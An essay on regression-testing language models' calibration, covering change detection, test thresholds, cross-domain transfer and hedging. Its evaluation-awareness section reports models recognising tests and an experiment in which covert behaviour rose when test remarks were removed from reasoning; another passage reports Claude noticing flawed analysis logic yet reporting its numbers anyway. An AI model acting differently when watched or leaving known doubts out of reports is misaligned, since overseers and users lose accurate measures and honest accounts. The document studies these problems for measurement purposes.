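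Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in small steps. For Llama 3, the test detected the smallest of these changes in almost 80% of trials with 2,000 prompts, and larger changes could be detected with fewer prompts. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They suggest setting the tolerance by measuring how far a harmless change, such as different sampling settings, moves the score.

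A tester could apply this method to calibration by using each answer's squared error as the score. But the alarm would also go off if the model became more accurate, so the tester would still have to split the Brier score to find out what had changed. The method also needs both versions of the model to answer the same prompts.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the text of the replies directly, without scoring them. Their preferred test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two replies from the old version match in 12 positions on average, as do two from the new version, but an old and a new reply match in only 9. The test statistic is then $12+12-2\times 9=6$, whereas for identical versions it would be near zero. To judge whether 6 is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the replies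 between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as hidden watermarks and model compression. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from how a model continued Wikipedia articles, which suggests that training rarely affects only its intended subject. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, at less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 gave replies with a different distribution from those of the models Meta had released.

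Such a difference does not show whether calibration has changed, but a tester could run this check every day and start a full calibration run whenever it finds a difference. The check will miss some changes, so regularly scheduled calibration runs are still necessary.

### What triggers a run, and who can do it

An announced update, a change to the prompt and a change to the amount of reasoning are all obvious reasons to rerun the test. Providers also change models without an announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a model were 30 points more overconfident on misrouted requests, its average overconfidence across all requests would rise by less than five points. The effect could also vary from hour to hour, so spreading a scheduled run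 over several days is safer than finishing it in a few minutes.

Stated confidence appears in the reply, so anyone with access to the model's API, including customers and regulators, can run the test. Where the provider offers dated versions, the tester should record the exact one, because a general name can point to a new model without warning. Ma and colleagues found a possible example in GPT-3.5. Between March and June 2023, its overall accuracy on toxic comments stayed comparable, but its answers became much less consistent when the same question was repeated 20 times. They suggest that its calibration may have changed.

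### Setting the thresholds beforehand

Before seeing any results, the tester has to decide how large a loss of calibration is acceptable, since otherwise it is easy to choose a limit that the new version happens to meet. The acceptable loss depends on how people use the model's stated confidence. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that operators should weigh the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. Suppose a company sends customers 10,000 answers a month without review because the model stated 90% confidence. If the accuracy of those answers falls from 90% to 88%, customers receive 200 more wrong answers a month, which may be tolerable for restaurant suggestions but not for drug doses.

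Chishti and colleagues recommend writing such limits into a contract that a new version has to meet before a company adopts it. In their example, at least 95% of a model's database code must pass its tests. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition, with no statistical basis. With 200 tasks, for example, a model whose true pass rate is 96% would fall below the 95% limit by chance in nearly one run in five.

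Finding no significant loss is also a weak reason to pass a model. If two versions each answer 200 different tasks at 90% confidence and both are right on exactly 90%, the result is compatible with a true loss of up to 4.9 points. A tester who can tolerate only three points should call this inconclusive and run more tasks. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point loss when calibration hasn't changed, each version must answer about 1,240 tasks. The tester should choose the tolerance first and calculate the number of tasks from it.

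### What to do after a failure

After an alarm, developers should check the test itself first. In the best-known study of changes in a released model, for example, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, a drop that Chishti and colleagues still cite as evidence of drift. Noise could not explain a drop this large, because according to Kaplan, Chen and colleagues also asked the same version twice and found disagreement rates of only 2.8% and 7.0%.

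The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the drop did not show a loss of skill. The newer version had put formatting marks around its code, so even correct code failed to run unless the marks were removed. They also criticised a test of recognising prime numbers because every number in it was prime. A model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it may never have had. The behaviour had changed in both cases, and the formatting change would have broken any program that ran the code directly. But a null run could not have revealed either problem, because both would affect repeated runs of the same version equally, so the tester also has to read some of the replies.

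If the test itself is sound, the next step is to repeat the run with a new seed. Requiring two failures in a row lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%. If both runs are the same size, it also lowers the chance of confirming a real loss from 80% to 64%, so the second run should be larger.

The right response to a loss of calibration depends on the kind of loss and on who is testing. A developer can delay the release or retrain the model. Chishti and colleagues advise customers to change the prompt, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again. Customers can also send answers at the affected confidence levels to a person for review, or relabel those levels after checking the correction on tasks not used to calculate it.

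If each update that passes becomes the new reference version, small losses of calibration can accumulate. With a tolerance of two points, ten updates that each make the model 1.5 points more overconfident could all pass, leaving it 15 points more overconfident in total. The tester can prevent this by comparing each new version with both the original reference version and the latest one.

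## Whether calibration on checkable tasks says anything about ordinary use

Sceptics object that a calibration environment tests a model where false confidence matters least. No program can check whether a contract clause would hold up in court or whether a mole needs a biopsy, and people rely on the model's confidence in such cases because they can't judge the answer themselves. A model could pass the multiplication test after every update while its calibration on legal and medical questions got steadily worse.

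Confidence on such questions often can't be scored directly. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, points out that a model can't tell on its own whether its answer is right, so the truth has to come from outside. Where nobody can supply it, there is nothing to compare the stated confidence with.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to expect that calibration won't transfer beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. It argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric and that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects. Neither warning is a measurement of transfer, and both apply best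 to models without calibration training, because a reward like RLCR depends on how often the model is right.

### Training on some subjects and testing on others

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics, using the same reward as RLCR, and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its smoothed ECE, which needs no grouping, fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. Accuracy stayed at about 6%, so higher accuracy cannot explain either change.

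This result supports a weaker claim than the one Wu and colleagues say it proves, that calibration is a learnable skill independent of factual knowledge. Average confidence seems to have fallen from about 88% to about 52%, on questions the model answered correctly 6% of the time. The trained model's Brier score was 0.341, while stating 6% on every question would have given 0.055. Wu and colleagues also describe the model as rivalling Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini's accuracy of 54.5% and error of 0.451 match those of a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time.

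The experiment has no SimpleQA result for the stated confidence of a model trained on the same problems with a plain right-or-wrong reward, so some of the improvement could come from training on mathematics in general. Such training seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the plain reward raised ECE on other subjects in all the earlier comparisons.

Calibration on mathematics was a poor guide to which method would work on facts. Wu and colleagues also took confidence from the critic, an extra network that predicts during reinforcement learning how well an answer will score. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic had an error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the confidence that the RLCR-style model stated. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the critic had the larger error, 0.665 compared with 0.459 for stated confidence.

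Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used larger models and more subject areas. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. For each training question, they sampled several answers and counted how many agreed with the most common one. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that percentage as its confidence. For example, if answers that eight of ten samples agree on are right 60% of the time, the model learns to state about 60% confidence.

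The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on all three sets together. Accuracy hardly changed.

| Test questions | Subject in training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (MMLU-Pro) | Yes | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Yes | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Yes | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | No | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
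| Law (LegalBench) | No | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | No | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

On every new subject, the model got better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely in medicine and law but less closely on TruthfulQA, where expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled.

A second experiment suggests why the results for ranking and level differed. Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state the raw agreement between its samples, without converting it to a share of right answers. AUROC on the training subjects stayed about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher. The ranking therefore seems to come from agreement, and the level from the conversion, which they calculated on the training questions. In a subject where the same agreement goes with lower accuracy than on those questions,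 the converted number will be too high.

The training also did not transfer to another way of expressing confidence. Steyvers and colleagues gave the models two questions and asked which one they were more likely to answer correctly. Training GPT-4.1-mini to make this choice did not improve the numerical confidence it stated on the new subjects, and training it to state confidence did not improve its choices. Training on both tasks lowered ECE to 0.15 in medicine and law and 0.13 on TruthfulQA, still above the original 0.10. In the Llama model, training on both improved stated confidence but made the choices slightly worse than training on choices alone. An operator who uses a model to choose which questions to pass to an expert therefore needs to test those choices separately.

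Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained simple predictors to estimate, before a model answered a question, whether its answer would be right. The predictors used hidden states, the numbers a network computes as it processes a question, from five open models instead of the models' text. With 500 training examples, the better kind of predictor had an ECE of 0.25 to 0.31 on a different question set from the same domain, such as another set of factual questions. When Kale moved predictors between factual recall, logic and mathematics, average ECE was 0.55 to 0.63, and more training examples did not reliably lower it.

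Those values are worse than they may look, because Kale balanced the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%, and stating 50% every time would have given an ECE of at most 0.15. But Kale reports only ECE for these transfers, so the predictors may still have ranked answers fairly well even if their probabilities were far too high or too low overall. The predictors also measure something other than stated confidence, and stated confidence might transfer better or worse.

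### Confidence that follows consistency

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers read this prediction from a small added layer, not from the model's text.

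Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on held-out topics. After training, the confidence read from the added layer had a correlation of 0.73. Some of that gain may come from reading a layer instead of text.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option, right or wrong. If a question has $M$ options and the model gives option $k$ the probability $p_k$, consistency is

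$$1+\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln M}$$

It is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if the model spreads it evenly.

On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, they correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The likely reason is that the medical questions were further from the training data. They covered whole new topics, such as ophthalmology, whereas the arithmetic questions fell between difficulty levels that the model had trained on. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. Across all questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as distance from the training data grew.

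Confidence that follows consistency cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. The model's accuracy on the question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its confidence is the same in both cases. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although it kept choosing the same wrong option on many of them. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal sign of the error.

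A model may notice its errors in multiplication more easily than its errors in ordinary use. If it slips at a random step, repeated attempts give different wrong products, and the disagreement is a reasonable sign of an error. But if it has learned a popular misconception or a law that has since been repealed, it gives the same wrong answer each time. Suppose a model states 90% confidence whenever its attempts nearly always agree. If 90% of those answers are right in multiplication and 75% in law, the model is perfectly calibrated in multiplication but overconfident by 15 points in law, and testing it on more multiplication won't reveal that overconfidence.

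Nobody has tested that explanation on generated tasks where the model states its confidence, and a model may also make some arithmetic errors consistently. A tester can check for this by asking each question ten times and separately scoring the questions that always get the same answer. Fixed sets of expert questions are useful here because they can include known misconceptions.

The study also leaves out much of how people use current models. Its models answered without written reasoning, and such reasoning might catch some firm errors. All of them were small enough to run compressed on a single processor. After training, they could predict their accuracy but could no longer answer the questions. It is unknown whether a large model that reasons before stating a percentage behaves the same way.

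However, one finding is encouraging for regression testing. The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to every set of questions. If a model's stated confidence in ordinary use depends on such a general signal, an update that damages the signal should worsen calibration on many subjects at once, including those a program can check. The tester should then choose tasks unlike any used to train the model's confidence, because on familiar tasks the model may still state the accuracy it learned there. This is a broader form of the shortcut of memorising confidence for each type of task.

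### Whether a loss on the test predicts a loss elsewhere

These studies improved a model's calibration on some questions and checked whether the improvement carried over to others. For a regression test to work, an update that worsens calibration on the test must usually worsen it in ordinary use too, whether or not improvements carry over. Training on multiplication might do nothing for calibration on medical questions, yet an update that makes the model state 95% confidence in every answer would damage both. It is also possible that improvements from training carry over well but a later update damages calibration in only one subject.

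There is indirect evidence on whether losses of calibration on generated tasks occur together with losses on questions like those people actually ask, but there seems to be no direct test. Such a test would measure calibration on both before and after each of many updates to a model.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing different models. Kale reports the ECE of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in each of three domains. When models state their confidence after answering, ECE on mathematics correlates with ECE on factual questions (0.64) and on logic (0.60). Nearly all of this correlation is due to Claude, which had the lowest error in all three domains. Without Claude, the correlations are −0.09 and 0.12. Seven models are too few to show whether calibration in one domain predicts calibration in another, and differences between models may not resemble the changes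 that an update makes to one model.

Studies that compare a single model before and after training are closer to what a regression test measures, and their results are less encouraging. The fine-tuning by Steyvers and colleagues lowered ECE on five sets of questions and raised it on the sixth. In each of the earlier experiments with the plain right-or-wrong reward, ECE fell on the training subject and rose on other subjects. This is a particular problem for arithmetic tests because this kind of training often uses mathematics.

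How useful the test is depends on how strongly the changes go together. Suppose that updates change a model's overconfidence by a standard deviation of five points, both on the test and in ordinary use, and that the average change is zero. If the changes follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ and the test shows a loss of $x$ points, the expected loss in use is $\rho x$, with a standard deviation of

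$$5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The table assumes that the tester measures the loss on the test exactly.

| Correlation | Expected loss in use after a 10-point loss on the test | Chance that use got no worse | Standard deviation in use if the test shows no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 points | 26% | 4.8 points |
| 0.6 | 6 points | 7% | 4.0 points |
| 0.9 | 9 points | below 0.1% | 2.2 points |

A large loss on the test would be a good reason to investigate even if the correlation were only moderate. A clean result is much less informative. At a correlation of 0.6, it reduces the standard deviation of the change in calibration in ordinary use only from 5.0 to 4.0 points, so a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

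A tester could estimate the correlation by running every version on both the generated tasks and a fixed set of expert questions. This would be slow with released versions alone, since even twelve independent updates with a measured correlation of 0.6 would give a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. Developers could learn more quickly because they can also test the intermediate versions they save during training, although neighbouring versions are too similar to count as independent.

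### Whether a model behaves differently in a test

Even on the same subject, a model's calibration could differ between a test and ordinary use because of evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Few users ask for 483 × 7,296 together with a probability from 0 to 100, so a model could recognise such a prompt as a test. If it then states its confidence more carefully than usual, its score will overstate its calibration in ordinary use.

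Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports such remarks in about 6% of transcripts from an automated audit, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. The rate was substantially higher than for earlier models. Counting remarks probably misses many cases, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that measurements inside the network suggested unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts.

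Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 made more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did, while data from another auditing tool suggested the opposite.

Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that on one set of artificial scenarios, the share of replies in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. The scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in that training. A developer who trains a model on calibration environments could likewise teach it to recognise them.

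Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes what a model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert behaviour increased when researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted such remarks into other reasoning. The effect was statistically clear but far from total. Anthropic, by contrast, reports only modest effects on behaviour so far for Sonnet 5, though it regards the trend as worth watching.

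These findings may be compatible, because the experiment changed the reasoning in scenarios about covert behaviour, while Anthropic's statement summarises a broad audit. Anthropic has also treated the problem as serious in particular cases. It decided not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

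None of this research measured stated confidence, so even the direction of any effect on calibration is unknown. If there is an effect, a regression test can reliably compare versions of a model only if they recognise tests equally often. For example, a model might be overconfident by 5 points when it recognises a test and by 15 points when it does not. If an update raises the share of test tasks it recognises from 20% to 80%, its measured overconfidence falls from 13 points to 7, even though its overconfidence with ordinary users has not changed.

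A tester can look for this by putting some of the tasks into realistic requests, such as an invoice with a total to check, and comparing the results with those from the standard prompt. Anthropic's experience suggests that basing these requests on real conversations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In its measurements, Sonnet 5 could distinguish wholly invented scenarios from real coding sessions. Measurements inside the network did not separate real sessions from scenarios built on them, but the model was better at telling them apart when Anthropic asked it directly how realistic they seemed.

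### Numbers, hedges and actions

Most users never ask for a probability. They read an answer in prose, perhaps with a "probably" in it, or let the model carry out a task. A well-calibrated probability helps them only if the model's wording and actions match it.

Wu and colleagues tried to train this agreement directly. They told a model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold $t$, and used Kalai's penalty for wrong answers with many thresholds. The share of questions the model refused hardly changed with the threshold. It refused too many even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers had no penalty.

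They had more success when the model stated a confidence and a program withheld any answer whose confidence fell below the threshold. A test of stated confidence is most directly relevant to this kind of use, because the stated confidence alone determines whether the user sees the answer. An operator who lets the model decide whether to answer needs to test those decisions directly.

Long answers add a difficulty, because a model's confidence in the whole answer may be accurate when its confidence in each statement is not. Wu and colleagues trained one model to state its confidence in every step of a mathematical solution, and multiplied these to get the confidence in the final answer. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the final answer, so a model that is too confident about every step can still look well calibrated overall. On the hard mathematics problems, the model's error was 0.166 for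 whole answers and 0.311 for individual steps, with GPT-5 judging the steps. Using the lowest confidence of any step instead of the product reduced the error for steps to 0.258 but raised the error for whole answers to 0.220.

Even for a single answer, a model's stated confidence depends on when the tester asks for it. Kale asked models for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.50 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.79 afterwards. Someone who uses a model's confidence to decide whether to give it a task therefore can't rely on a test that asks only after the answer.

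Models can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. Anthropic gave Claude data to analyse with code that mishandled some of it, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. In the most common failure, Claude noticed the questionable logic but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on this test than Opus 4.8. A test that scores only stated probabilities could miss such a failure, because the model may express doubt when asked but leave it out of its report.

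Different forms of overconfidence can change by different amounts in the same release. thezvi summarises Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 as a tenfold drop in overconfidence when the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, and a smaller improvement in overall honesty. Early users still complained that the model was overconfident about factual claims. These complaints are anecdotal, but they concern ordinary conversations, which a coding test leaves out.

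A model's abstention rate can't replace these tests either. On AA-Omniscience, Sonnet 5 declined 26.6% of the questions and got 26.5% wrong, while the more knowledgeable Claude Mythos 5 declined 5.7% and got 20.9% wrong. Anthropic says it had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, so the result may partly reflect that fault rather than a specific loss of calibration.

How people react to stated confidence also matters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that a precise number can make users trust an answer too much, even when the model is well calibrated on average. A well-calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and a user who stops checking at 80% will accept all of those errors.

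A tester can extend a calibration environment to prose by asking each question in two separate conversations, once as a user would and once with a request for a probability. Suppose the model hedges in prose on 60% of the questions to which it gives a confidence near 50%, and after an update it hedges on only 20% of them. If its stated probabilities and accuracy haven't changed, the model will pass the ordinary calibration test, but users will see far fewer warnings. The program can still check the answers exactly, but a person or another language model has to decide which replies contain a hedge.
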